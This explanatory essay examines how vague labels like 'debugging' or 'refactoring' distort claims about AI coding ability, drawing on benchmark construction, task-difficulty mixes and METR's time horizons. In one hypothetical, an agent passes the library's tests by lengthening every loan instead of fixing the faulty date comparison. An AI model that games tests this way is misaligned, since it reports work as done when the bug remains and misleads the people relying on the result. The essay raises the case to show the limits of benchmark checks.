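# How loose task labels inflate or deflate claims about AI coding ability

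## What a claim about AI coding ability is made of

Refactoring is restructuring code without changing what the program does. Giving a variable (a named value in a program) a clearer name counts as refactoring. Rename Variable appears in "A First Set of Refactorings", the chapter of Martin Fowler's textbook on the techniques he considers most useful to learn first. Many code editors have a built-in command for it, and JetBrains, which makes one such editor, acknowledges in its manual that renaming "may seem like a trivial refactoring". Moving 244 files of F Prime, NASA's framework for flight software, from one overgrown header (a file of shared definitions that other files use) to a new one also counts as refactoring. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses that job as a test for AI.

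Since 2025, software developers have had AI tools that take on programming jobs of very different sizes. People describe what these tools can do in everyday programming terms, saying that AI can refactor code, debug it, or build an app. Debugging can mean fixing a misspelt name or a crash that nobody can reproduce, and an app can be a shopping list or a bank's payment system. Refactoring jobs vary about as much as debugging jobs, so someone who reads that "AI can refactor code" has to guess which job the writer meant.

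A claim about AI coding ability has five parts, but the short form "the agent can do X" states only the first, the task label, which is the everyday name for a kind of work. The second is the task sample, the particular jobs somebody tried the agent on. The third is the specification, which is everything the agent receives about a job before it starts. The fourth is the acceptance criterion, the test, rubric or human judgement used to decide whether the job counts as finished. The fifth is the comparison with a person, with an earlier model, or with doing the work without AI.

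### One bug, from complaint to score

One invented example illustrates all five. A town library lends books for 21 days, and its software e-mails a notice when a book is overdue. Readers complain that the notice arrives on the due date, when they still have until closing time to return the book.

The program is stored in a repository, which contains all its files and the history of changes to them. A line in one of those files sends the notice if today is on or after the due date, but it should do so only if today is after the due date. The fix is to replace that line. A patch is a record of the lines a change removes and adds, and the patch for this fix removes one line and adds one.

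To check the patch, the library's programmer writes automated tests, small programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the right answer. One test lends an imaginary book, moves the clock forward 21 days and checks that no notice goes out. It fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code. A second test moves the clock forward 22 days and checks that a notice does go out. It passed on the old code and must still pass, because otherwise a patch that simply switched off all notices would be accepted. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement in SWE-bench, a widely used collection of tasks drawn from real problem reports, where a patch must make certain failing tests pass without breaking others that already passed.

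A coding agent is a language model together with software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. An agent given the readers' complaint might search the repository for the word "overdue", open the right file, change the line and run the tests. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, point out that the model is only one part of the agent, since the surrounding software determines which tools the model has and how much of the earlier work stays in its context. A careful claim therefore names both the model and the software.

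A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks with a procedure for scoring the results. ACM SIGSOFT, a professional body for software engineering, asks the makers of a new benchmark for four things in its research standards. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) lists them as the quality to be measured, the metrics, the measurement procedure and the task sample. The usual metric is the resolve rate, the share of attempted tasks that meet the acceptance criterion. If the library's bug is one of 100 in a benchmark and the agent's patches pass the tests on 70, the resolve rate is 70 percent. The agent's chance of fixing a particular bug may be different, since it might always fix the library's notices and never fix some other bug.

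### What the label leaves out

Many software projects ask programmers to start the message for each commit (a change saved to the repository's history) with a label for the type of change. The European Commission's *Git Commit Guidelines*, which reproduce the rules of the web framework AngularJS, use "feat" for a new feature, "fix" for a bug fix and "refactor" for a change that "neither fixes a bug nor adds a feature". All three definitions depend on the purpose of the change, so each can apply to a change of ten characters or ten thousand lines.

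Fowler's definition of refactoring is narrower, but it does not specify size either. For Fowler, refactoring changes a program's internal structure to make it easier to understand and modify, without changing its external behaviour. The programmer works in small steps and keeps the system running after each one. Many small steps can add up to a large change, so both the renamed variable and the flight software can qualify. Much of what people call refactoring does not. In *Refactoring Malapropism* (2004), Fowler objected that a system left broken for a couple of days is undergoing restructuring, a more general activity, and half conceded that he had lost the argument over the word. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) applies the word to rewriting a whole repository in another programming language.

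The most obvious thing missing from a task label is the size of the task. Shayanfar and colleagues note that "bug fix" can describe both a small correction in one file and a change to a component that many other parts of a program share. They then measured how much the tasks under such labels differ between benchmarks.

A label also doesn't show obscurity, meaning how hard it is to find out what needs changing. The library's readers all but identify the faulty line. Suppose instead that the notices went out early at only one branch, and only on some nights, because a server there keeps its clock in a different time zone. The patch might again be a single line, so counting changed lines wouldn't distinguish the two bugs, but a programmer could spend days finding where that line belongs.

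Tasks with the same label can also differ in risk. A mistake in correcting the wording of a notice can embarrass the library, while a mistake in correcting how it calculates fines can charge thousands of people the wrong amount. Some projects mark one kind of risk separately. Blockly's *Commit message guide*, written for contributors to a toolkit for block-based programming, uses an exclamation mark after the type to warn that a change may break other developers' apps. The mark can follow any type, so "fix" and "fix!" describe changes with the same purpose but different possible consequences.

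Labels can be unreliable even about purpose. A programmer who fixes a bug while adding a feature has two purposes, but the common convention, the Conventional Commits specification, gives them only one slot to record both. *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) studies this problem. According to *ComBeautify* (2026), the specification formally defines only two types, "feat" and "fix", and developers may invent their own.

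### From the label to a result

Whoever tests an agent has to decide what the loose label covers, starting with the task sample. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) separates four levels that a measurement should pass through. In the library's case, the first would be the loose idea of debugging. The second is a definition somebody could argue with, such as "given a user's written complaint about a small program, find the cause and remove it without damaging anything else". The third is the instrument, here 100 bugs with their tests, and the fourth is an individual result, such as pass or fail on the overdue notices. Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. The researchers then have a number but no agreed account of the construct, the ability the number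 is supposed to measure.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, treat benchmark results as inferences about ability, whereas others present them as direct measurements of it. How broadly the inference applies depends on the tasks sampled. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a benchmark measuring the repair of reported problems may be weak evidence about moving a system to new technology or developing a feature over a long period, and advises choosing tasks to fit the claim. JetBrains' *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* is named for the gap between a score on particular tasks and a verdict of "good at coding", and recommends reading benchmarks as probes of specific behaviours.

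The same bug can be a harder or easier job depending on what the agent is told. An agent might receive only the readers' complaint that notices come too early, or it might receive a note that the date comparison in a certain file should exclude the due date. In the second case, somebody else has already diagnosed the bug, and the agent has to do little more than type the change. Both versions would count as one bug fix in a table of results. New features vary in the same way. Shayanfar and colleagues note that some benchmarks give the agent the names of the functions it should write, while others leave it to work them out.

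Then somebody has to decide whether the bug is gone. The agent could leave the faulty comparison alone and lengthen every loan from 21 days to 22. No notice would go out on day 21, one would go out on day 22, and both tests would pass. But the program would now print day 22 as the due date on the reader's slip, so the notice would still arrive on the due date. A benchmark with only those two tests would count the task as resolved, although a librarian would reject the fix. Shayanfar and colleagues account for this limit by defining "resolved" to mean only that the patch passed the benchmark's check, which does not establish that the program's maintainers would accept it.

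Tests can also reject correct solutions. Benchmark makers often build a task from a change that a human programmer made, called the reference patch or gold patch, and take the tests from the same change. If that programmer had put the library's fix in a new function called "is_past_due", the test might call the function by that name. An agent that fixed the original line instead would fail, even though the notices would go out on the right day.

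Readers need a comparison to interpret the result. One option is human completion time, the time a skilled person takes or would probably take. The library's own programmer might need five minutes for the overdue notices and a newcomer an hour, so it matters which person is used for the comparison. AI companies more often compare a new model with earlier ones, as Berndt and colleagues describe. A rise from 50 bugs fixed in 100 to 70 is good evidence of progress on those bugs, but it doesn't help the library decide whether to keep its programmer. For that decision, the useful comparison is between the programmer working with the agent and the same programmer working without it, counting the time spent writing the request and reading the patch.

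No single method supplies all of these comparisons. Evidence about AI coding comes mainly from benchmarks, surveys and field studies. Benchmarks score what agents produce on a fixed set of tasks. In surveys, developers report which kinds of work they use AI for and how much they think it helps. Field studies measure how developers' own work changes when they have AI. "Debugging" means something different in each. In a benchmark it means fixing the bugs somebody selected, in a survey it means whatever the respondent had in mind, and in a field study it means fixing the bugs that happened to turn up.

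### Inflating and deflating

An inflated claim makes AI coding ability look greater than the evidence supports for the work the reader has in mind, and a deflated claim makes it look smaller.

A loose label can inflate a claim. For example, an agent might fix 95 out of 100 bugs that resemble the library's, each with a clear complaint and a one-line fix, and the headline might read "AI can debug software." A hospital manager whose records system freezes every few weeks, for no reason anyone has found, sees the headline and cancels a contract with a specialist. The score was accurate, but none of the bugs tested were like the hospital's.

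For an example of deflation, suppose a researcher collects 100 bugs that one agent has failed to fix, tries a closely related agent on them, and reports that it fixed four, under the headline that AI cannot debug. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, explains that if a test contains only items that a certain system gets wrong, that system scores zero by construction, and similar systems will score badly whatever their general ability. Bowman was writing about research on language processing, where people also cited the failures of old systems as if current ones shared them. Citing outdated failures does at least as much damage with coding agents, because developers replace the models so quickly. Bowman did not think this made hype any less harmful, but worried that researchers who understate what systems do lose the trust of people who can see the systems working, and leave everyone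 less prepared for stronger ones.

Both definitions depend on the reader's own work, so one accurate sentence can mislead two people in opposite directions. Suppose a report states that an agent resolves 40 of 100 refactoring tasks, all about as large as the flight-software job. A programmer who wants to rename some variables will think the agent is far worse at renaming than it is. A bank that plans to rewrite its payment system in a new language may conclude from the same sentence that the agent has a 40% chance of success, which is too high.

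## How a label becomes a set of benchmark tasks

Benchmark makers usually take their reference patches from GitHub, a website where people store repositories and discuss changes to them. On GitHub, an issue is a report of a bug or a request for something new. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers can merge (accept) or turn down. When a merged pull request resolves an issue, a benchmark maker can use the issue as the request, the code from before the change as the starting point, and the merged change as the reference patch.

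Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set a pattern with *SWE-bench* that many later benchmark makers copied or reacted against. They chose repositories, filtered the pull requests, took the task text from the issues and attached tests. People describe the result as "resolving issues" or, more loosely, "fixing bugs". Those labels fit the raw material and the finished benchmark equally well, although each step changed the work they describe.

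### From repository to task

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, because popular projects tend to be better maintained and have more tests. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) started with 8,577 mainly Python repositories, each with more than 1,000 stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark). Of these, 2,609 also had an open-source licence, more than 200 issues and pull requests, and a few other signs of activity. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) requires only about 100 stars, but also at least 10,000 lines of code and a recognisable testing framework. The town library's lending program has too few stars to qualify. Scores for "debugging" therefore come from well-known projects with good tests, and the library has to guess how far those scores apply to its own code.

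Jimenez and colleagues then filtered the pull requests, keeping merged ones that resolved an issue and changed a test file. They ran the tests before and after each change and dropped every task in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, about one for every 39 pull requests. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) started on a larger scale, with 29.5 million pull requests from 145,000 repositories. Requiring tests removed a large fraction of them, and requiring a linked issue as well cut the pool by nearly a factor of ten.

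These rules make automatic scoring possible, but they exclude any bug that a programmer fixes without filing a report. They also exclude failures that no test can reproduce, such as the hospital records system freezing every few weeks.

*FEA-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that SWE-bench restricts tasks whose tests crash before the change is made because they refer to something that does not exist yet. Tests for a newly added function almost always crash this way, so the restriction reduces the share of tasks that add features. Even so, *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 18 to 22 percent of SWE-bench tasks are feature requests, so a SWE-bench score does not measure bug fixing alone.

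A further round of filtering produced SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task subset that became the usual one to report. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), human software engineers removed tasks with underspecified issues or overly restrictive tests. The filtering was meant to improve quality, but the remaining tasks are also smaller. Li and colleagues found that the average reference patch changes 37.7 lines in the full benchmark, where the largest changes 5,888, and 14.3 lines in the Verified subset.

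Benchmarks also differ in how they describe the task to the agent. SWE-bench provides the original issue as its author wrote it, which averages 195 words. For pull requests without an issue, SWE-rebench V2 generates a problem statement from the pull request's description and the patch that solves the task.

Finally, SWE-bench tasks have a median of 51 tests that check existing functionality, but in 60 percent of tasks only one test has to go from failing to passing.

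### Three kinds of "feature implementation"

Three benchmarks are meant to test whether agents can add features to existing software. If a town library wanted to let readers renew loans online, each benchmark would turn that request into a different task.

Li and colleagues built FEA-Bench from pull requests that added at least one new function or class (a bundle of related functions and data), with the new parts making up more than a quarter of the edited lines. They kept only those whose descriptions GPT-4o, a language model, classified as "new feature". This left 1,401 tasks from 83 repositories. In the library's case, the agent would be given the name and inputs of a new function, "renew_loan", and would have to write it and adjust the code around it. The average reference patch changes 128.5 lines, about 41 of them outside the new functions and classes.

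FeatBench, which has 156 tasks, takes nearly the opposite approach. According to Shayanfar and colleagues, its tasks come from pull requests that modify existing functions without adding or deleting any, and a language model rewrote the information in each pull request as a request without implementation hints. The library's agent would have to find the functions that already handle due dates and change them so that a date can move.

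Zhou and colleagues built FeatureBench by removing working features from existing programs. To remove a feature such as renewals, they run its tests and record which functions the tests call. They delete the functions that only renewals need and keep those that other tests also use. Then they check that the renewal tests fail, that the other tests still pass, and that restoring the code makes all the tests pass. The agent has to write the missing code. In a smaller group of tasks, it gets no surrounding code and builds the feature from a description of its interface.

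FeatureBench tasks are far larger than the others. In the tasks set inside an existing repository, the average reference patch has 790 lines in about 16 files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files for SWE-bench. Zhou and colleagues reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 5.2 percent of the FeatureBench tasks whose repositories also appear in SWE-bench, while it scored 74.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The best result on the full set of 200 FeatureBench tasks was 12.5 percent, from GPT-5.1-Codex.

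The selection rules account for part of that gap. Zhou and colleagues built 3,825 task environments but kept only those with more than 100 lines to write and at least 10 checks to pass, because they wanted to challenge the best agents. The claim "AI can implement only one feature in eight" would therefore be deflated for a company whose features usually take 30 lines, while the SWE-bench score, which also includes some feature requests, would be inflated for one whose features take 800.

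### A profile of the change behind the label

Shayanfar and colleagues wanted to test how well agents implement features but could not tell which benchmark to choose. They therefore measured the reference patches of 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks: FEA-Bench, FeatBench, FeatureBench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite (230 tasks), another collection of reported issues. They first had a language model sort the task descriptions by commit type, such as "fix" or "feat". By label, the benchmarks covered two kinds of work, with "fix" dominating SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite and "feat" dominating the other three.

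The measurements form what they call the Spread–Novelty–Centrality profile. Spread describes how widely a patch is distributed over the repository, and it has two indicators. One is normalized entropy, which shows how evenly the changed lines fall across files. If a patch touches *n* files, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are each file's share of the changed lines, then

normalized entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log₂ *p*ₙ) / log₂ *n*

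A patch that touches a single file gets 0, and a patch that divides its lines evenly among two or more files gets 1. The other indicator, radius, shows how much of the folder structure the patch reaches:

radius = folders on the paths to the changed files / all folders in the repository

Novelty compares additions with deletions:

novelty = lines added / (lines added + lines deleted)

In the example of the library's overdue notices, suppose the programmer repairs the date comparison more thoroughly. The patch deletes two lines and adds six in "library/notices/send.py", and adds two more in "library/loans/dates.py". The files' shares of the ten changed lines are 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) / log₂ 2, or 0.72. The paths to the two files run through three folders ("library", "notices" and "loans"), so in a repository with 20 folders the radius is 3/20, or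 0.15. Eight of the ten changed lines are additions, so the novelty is 0.8.

The original fix, which replaced one line in "send.py", has an entropy of 0, a radius of 0.10 and a novelty of 0.5. Both patches address the same complaint, and a programmer would label both "fix".

The formulas don't capture some differences between edits. Entropy is 1 whether the changes are spread evenly over two files or ten. Novelty measures only the form of the edit, so ten lines of comments raise it as much as ten lines of a new algorithm.

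Centrality describes the code that a patch touches, using four indicators. Two are based on imports, the links by which one module (in Python, usually one file) uses code from another. Fan-in is the share of all import links in the repository that lead to the modules the patch changes, and fan-out is the share that lead out of them. Churn is the share of commits in the previous 180 days that touched any of the patch's files. Mass combines the length of the changed functions with the number of separate paths through them, as a share of the repository's total. If the loans, fines and notices modules all import the library's date module, a one-line change to the date module has a high fan-in, and the programmer has more to think about than in a typical one-line change.

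To compare benchmarks, Shayanfar and colleagues reduced each axis to one number per task. They then grouped the benchmarks on each axis, using a statistical procedure that separates benchmarks only if they differ significantly and by at least 0.2 standard deviations. This produced four groups on each axis, and every pair of benchmarks fell into different groups on at least two of the three axes. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite fell into different groups on all three, although both consist mainly of fixes.

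Several differences follow from how the makers built the tasks. FeatBench excludes added functions, so its tasks have about the same novelty as the bug fixes in SWE-Gym Lite. Novelty in FeatureBench is close to 1 because restoring deleted code means adding lines. FEA-Bench has the lowest centrality of the three feature benchmarks, probably because new functions have little history and few other modules depend on them yet. These differences are a good reason not to substitute one benchmark for another, but a gap of 0.2 standard deviations is small, and two collections that far apart can still share many similar tasks.

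To see whether these characteristics were related to agents' success, Shayanfar and colleagues ran six agents on every task between April and June 2026, for a total of 14,922 runs. Three agents used Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and three used Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes. For all six, the resolved tasks tended to have lower spread and centrality than the unresolved ones. For novelty, resolved tasks were more common at both extremes and unresolved ones in the middle, where patches mix additions with deletions.

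These associations are modest, with Cramér's V ranging from 0.14 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. FEA-Bench supplies more than half of the tasks in the pool, and the calculation does not adjust for that. Nobody could use the profile to predict whether an agent will resolve a particular task.

Shayanfar and colleagues also state that the profile measures the reference patch, not the effort behind it. It would not reflect the days of searching behind the one-line fix for the library's time-zone bug. It can also overstate the work required. Comments and documentation make up a third of the reference lines in FeatureBench, and Opus 4.6 often passed the tests there with smaller patches than the reference. On FeatBench, though, its accepted patches were usually larger than the reference. All 2,487 tasks are in Python, and none of the five benchmarks was chosen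 to represent refactoring.

### What current benchmarks claim to measure

AI companies have largely moved on to other benchmarks. Berndt and colleagues found nine coding benchmarks in the reports that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the leading models in October 2026. None of the nine was among the five that Shayanfar and colleagues profiled.

For each of the nine benchmarks, one of the researchers, with help from a language model, searched the original publication for the ability its makers said they were measuring. FrontierSWE had published too little to analyse. Of the other eight, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual stated the ability explicitly. Berndt and colleagues inferred it from the tasks for the remaining six, and they warn that these inferred labels do not show what the makers intended.

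Three of the eight benchmarks are grouped under "software engineering capability". DeepSWE consists of 113 long programming tasks that people wrote from scratch. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 GitHub issues in nine programming languages. SWE-Atlas has 284 tasks, of which 124 involve answering questions about existing code, 90 writing tests and 70 refactoring. A company could improve its model's answers to questions about code and truthfully report progress on a software engineering benchmark, but a reader would probably not realize that the progress was in answering questions.

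A reader could sort this out if each task came with a description of what kind of job it was. Berndt and colleagues checked which details the makers record about individual tasks, this time for seven benchmarks, because the FrontierCode tasks are not public. Six name the repository, four give the programming language, and only two record difficulty. Terminal-Bench gives an estimate of how long an expert would need, and SWE-bench Pro marks some tasks as hard. For the other five, readers have to work out the difficulty separately to know whether an agent failed on the hard tasks or the easy ones.

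Berndt and colleagues complain that nobody can judge whether a benchmark's tasks cover a construct that was never stated. They do not conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid. They recorded what the publications say and did not check every benchmark's own validation work.

### Whether a score carries over to another label

Loose labels do harm partly because coding ability varies by task. An agent that is good at resolving issues may not be equally good at writing new functions, so it matters which of the two a benchmark tests.

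In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) built three kinds of task from the code of Django, a framework for building websites. They chose Django because it supplies 46 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so models trained for that benchmark should be familiar with its code. In the first kind of task, the model writes a missing method (a function that belongs to a class) from a description. In the second, it completes a method from the first half. In the third, it receives a file with one corrupted method and the resulting error output, and has to find and repair the method. The researchers check the answers by running Django's own tests.

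They then took seven models that other teams had fine-tuned, or trained further, on the kind of issue resolution that SWE-bench tests. They compared each with its original model on the three Django tasks and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems. All seven had improved by 13 to 33 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, but on the other four tests, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original in 18 of 28 comparisons.

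The losses varied by task. Six of the seven models became slightly better at writing a method from a description, but six became worse at completing one. Six also became worse at repair, which is surprising because issue resolution and program repair are both called bug fixing. One of these six, Skywork-SWE, rose from 7 to 38 percent on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 47 to 42 percent on repairing Django methods.

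Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen models on one Django task at a time. The models improved at the task they were trained on in all six cases, but got worse at the other tasks in 13 of 18 comparisons.

These results call for caution, partly because the models were small and open, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Each had one attempt per task, so differences of a point or two mean little. They also had to answer in one go, without agent software, which may disadvantage a model that has learned to search files and run tests. Two of the seven models sometimes failed to give their answers in the required form.

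The study is therefore good evidence that narrow training can raise a score under one label without helping under another. It is much weaker evidence about the leading models, because companies train those on many kinds of work. Shibaev and colleagues acknowledge that when two models are far apart in overall strength, the stronger one usually wins on most tasks. When models are closer in strength, the ranking can change from task to task. For example, Qwen3-32B beat Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench Verified, 23 percent to 7, but lost on completing Django methods, 44 percent to 60.

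Fu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CoreCodeBench*, tested stronger models and kept the code more nearly constant. They selected important blocks of code from 12 Python repositories and turned them into three kinds of task. For a development task, they removed the block and described what it should do. For a bug-fixing task, they replaced it with a faulty version designed by one language model and written by another. For a test-driven task, they removed the block and supplied the tests that the new code had to pass. They also made a version of each kind that spans several connected functions, which gives six task types. Including an extra-hard set, the benchmark has 1,524 tasks.

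The table gives the percentage of single-function tasks that each of five of their nine models solved. The models date from 2025, so the differences between columns matter more here than the percentages themselves.

| Model | Development | Bug fixing | Test-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.2 | 62.8 | 73.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.3 | 51.7 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.7 | 53.6 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62.1 | 41.0 | 57.6 |
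| Kimi K2 | 59.0 | 29.6 | 51.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 came first at development and third at bug fixing. GPT-5.2 came second at bug fixing but fifth at development, behind Kimi K2. Someone choosing between GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 by their development results would pick Kimi K2, which fixes far fewer bugs.

Fu and colleagues also asked whether a model that completed one job on a function completed the other jobs on the same function. For each pair of job types, they divided the number of functions on which a model succeeded at both by the number on which it succeeded at either. Complete agreement would give 1, but even the best models stayed below 0.7. Part of the shortfall arises because a model's success rate differs between jobs. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 68 percent of development tasks and 52 percent of bug fixes, so if those rates held on the functions the two sets share, its overlap could not exceed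 about 0.76. The rest of the shortfall suggests that a model that can write a function may not be able to repair it.

Tasks that span several functions were much harder. The best development score fell from 68 percent to 18 percent. No model solved any of the bug-fixing tasks with several connected bugs, although Gemini 3 Pro fixed 79 percent of the same bugs when given them one at a time. But there were only ten such tasks, which is weak evidence for a general claim that AI cannot fix connected bugs. The bugs were also artificial, and every repository was in Python with good tests.

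### Bug reports that were not bugs

Long before coding agents existed, researchers who studied software failures had a similar problem with labels. To find which parts of a program had the most bugs, they relied on issue trackers, the databases where projects file bug reports and other requests. Each entry has a type, such as "bug" or "improvement", so a single database query collects every entry labeled a bug.

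In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) read 7,401 reports marked as fixed in five open-source Java projects and classified each by hand, based on the work the programmers had done. By their rules, 33.8 percent of the reports filed as bugs were not bugs. Some asked for improvements or new features, some led only to documentation changes, and a few were for refactoring. Across all report types, 42.6 percent of reports were filed under the wrong type.

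Reports were mislabeled in both directions. One report to Lucene, a search library, was filed as a bug, but programmers had to build a new versioning mechanism to resolve it. Another, to the web server Tomcat, was filed as a feature request, but a programmer resolved it by correcting one line. The types a tracker offered also affected the labels. Two of the projects used Bugzilla, a tracker that offered few types besides "bug" and "feature request". More than half of their feature requests turned out to be something else, compared with less than 10 percent in the three projects whose tracker had more types.

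"Wrong" here means wrong by the researchers' rules, which other people might dispute. For example, they classed excessive memory use caused by an inefficient algorithm as a case for improvement, though users might well have called it a bug. The 2013 percentages also do not apply directly to the Python projects in today's benchmarks. But the mislabelling affected research at the time. On average, 39 percent of the files recorded as defective had never contained a bug, so a researcher looking for the most error-prone code could instead find the code with the most new features.

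Herzig and colleagues spent 725 hours checking the reports. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o for the final sorting of pull requests by purpose, to identify those that really added new features.

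## How the mix of easy and hard tasks sets the score

Suppose a benchmark maker has checked every report by hand, as Herzig and colleagues did, and every task labelled "bug" really is a bug. The score still depends on how many of those bugs are easy. The task mix is the shares of easy, medium and hard tasks in a task sample. Together with the agent's resolve rate at each level, it fixes the overall result:

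score = (share of easy tasks × resolve rate on easy tasks) + (share of medium tasks × resolve rate on medium tasks) + (share of hard tasks × resolve rate on hard tasks)

This holds for any benchmark that counts every task equally, even if nobody has recorded which tasks are hard.

An invented agent, X, resolves 95 percent of easy bugs, 70 percent of medium ones and 25 percent of hard ones. On a benchmark that is 60 percent easy, 30 percent medium and 10 percent hard, X scores 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 25, or 80.5 percent. On one that is 10 percent easy, 30 percent medium and 60 percent hard, X scores 45.5 percent. A second invented agent, Y, is worse than X at every level, with resolve rates of 90, 60 and 15 percent.

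| Agent | Score on the 60/30/10 mix | Score on the 10/30/60 mix |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80.5 | 45.5 |
| Y | 73.5 | 36.0 |

If Y's makers report its score on the first benchmark and X's makers report its score on the second, Y appears 28 points better at debugging, and a buyer who trusted the label would choose the weaker agent.

The mix also matters when reading a single score. Suppose an easy bug takes a programmer 10 minutes, a medium one an hour and a hard one six hours. A hundred bugs in the 60/30/10 mix would take 100 hours: 10 for the easy ones, 30 for the medium ones and 60 for the hard ones. X resolves 80.5 percent of these bugs, but they account for only 45.5 percent of the hours. A manager who reads "AI fixes 80 percent of bugs" and expects to save 80 percent of debugging time would overestimate the savings, even before counting the time spent checking the patches.

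### Separating the mix from the ability

Demographers had the same problem with death rates. A town full of retired people can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if people of every age are healthier there. In 1955 the American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two such rates into a part that comes from the composition of the groups and a part that comes from the rates within them. For two benchmark scores, the parts are:

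mix part = sum over levels of (difference in share × average of the two resolve rates)

ability part = sum over levels of (difference in resolve rate × average of the two shares)

From Y on the first benchmark to X on the second, the share of easy tasks falls by 0.5 and the share of hard tasks rises by 0.5. The two agents' resolve rates average 92.5 percent on easy tasks and 20 percent on hard ones, so the mix part is −0.5 × 92.5 + 0.5 × 20, or −36.25 points. X's resolve rates are higher by 5, 10 and 10 points on easy, medium and hard tasks, whose average shares are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. The ability part is therefore 0.35 × 5 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.35 × 10, or +8.25 points. The two parts add up to the 28-point deficit.

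The table shows the same result more directly. X leads Y by 7 points on the first benchmark and 9.5 on the second, an average of 8.25. On the harder benchmark, X's score falls by 35 points and Y's by 37.5, an average of 36.25.

Readers who have the resolve rates by level can also apply them to their own mix of tasks. A team whose bugs are 20 percent easy, 50 percent medium and 30 percent hard could expect X to resolve about 61.5 percent of them, provided its bugs resemble the benchmark's at each level. But Berndt and colleagues found that few current benchmarks record the difficulty of individual tasks, so readers can seldom do this calculation.

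### SWE-bench Verified in minutes and hours

SWE-bench Verified is an exception, because OpenAI collected estimates of how long its tasks would take. In 2024 the company asked 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. The developers looked for vague issues and unfair tests, and estimated whether an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours for each fix.

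OpenAI reported in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that 77.8 percent of the reviewed tasks were estimated to take less than an hour. Among the 500 tasks that became SWE-bench Verified, the share was 91 percent, and about two fifths were estimated to take less than 15 minutes. Only 45 were estimated to take more than an hour, including three estimated at more than four hours.

With that mix, an agent could fail every task longer than an hour and still score 91 percent. Zhou and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74.4 percent, or 372 resolved tasks. If those included all 45 of the longer tasks, the model resolved 72 percent of the shorter ones, and if they included none, it resolved 82 percent. The overall score doesn't show how many of the longer tasks the model resolved. Publishing a separate resolve rate for them would help, but with 45 tasks, a rate of 50 percent would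 have a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

The mix of easy and hard tasks explains only part of why GPT-4o scored 16 percent on the original SWE-bench but 33.2 percent on the Verified subset. The share of tasks over an hour was about 13 points lower in Verified. Even if GPT-4o had resolved none of those tasks, by Kitagawa's formula the shift would account for at most about four of the 17 points. OpenAI also found that GPT-4o's resolve rate had risen within the time bands. Removing tasks with vague issues or unfair tests had made the remaining ones more solvable at a given length.

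In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because it had found more faulty tests. The time bands were the developers' estimates of how long a fix would take, not measured times.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times people on the tasks. It then describes a model by the length of task it can handle instead of the share of a task sample it resolves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

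METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate such a number. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task's length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

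Next, METR runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. METR fits it to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight. The curve can be written as

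chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* determines how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For an agent with a horizon of two hours and a *b* of 1, the formula gives an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour task.

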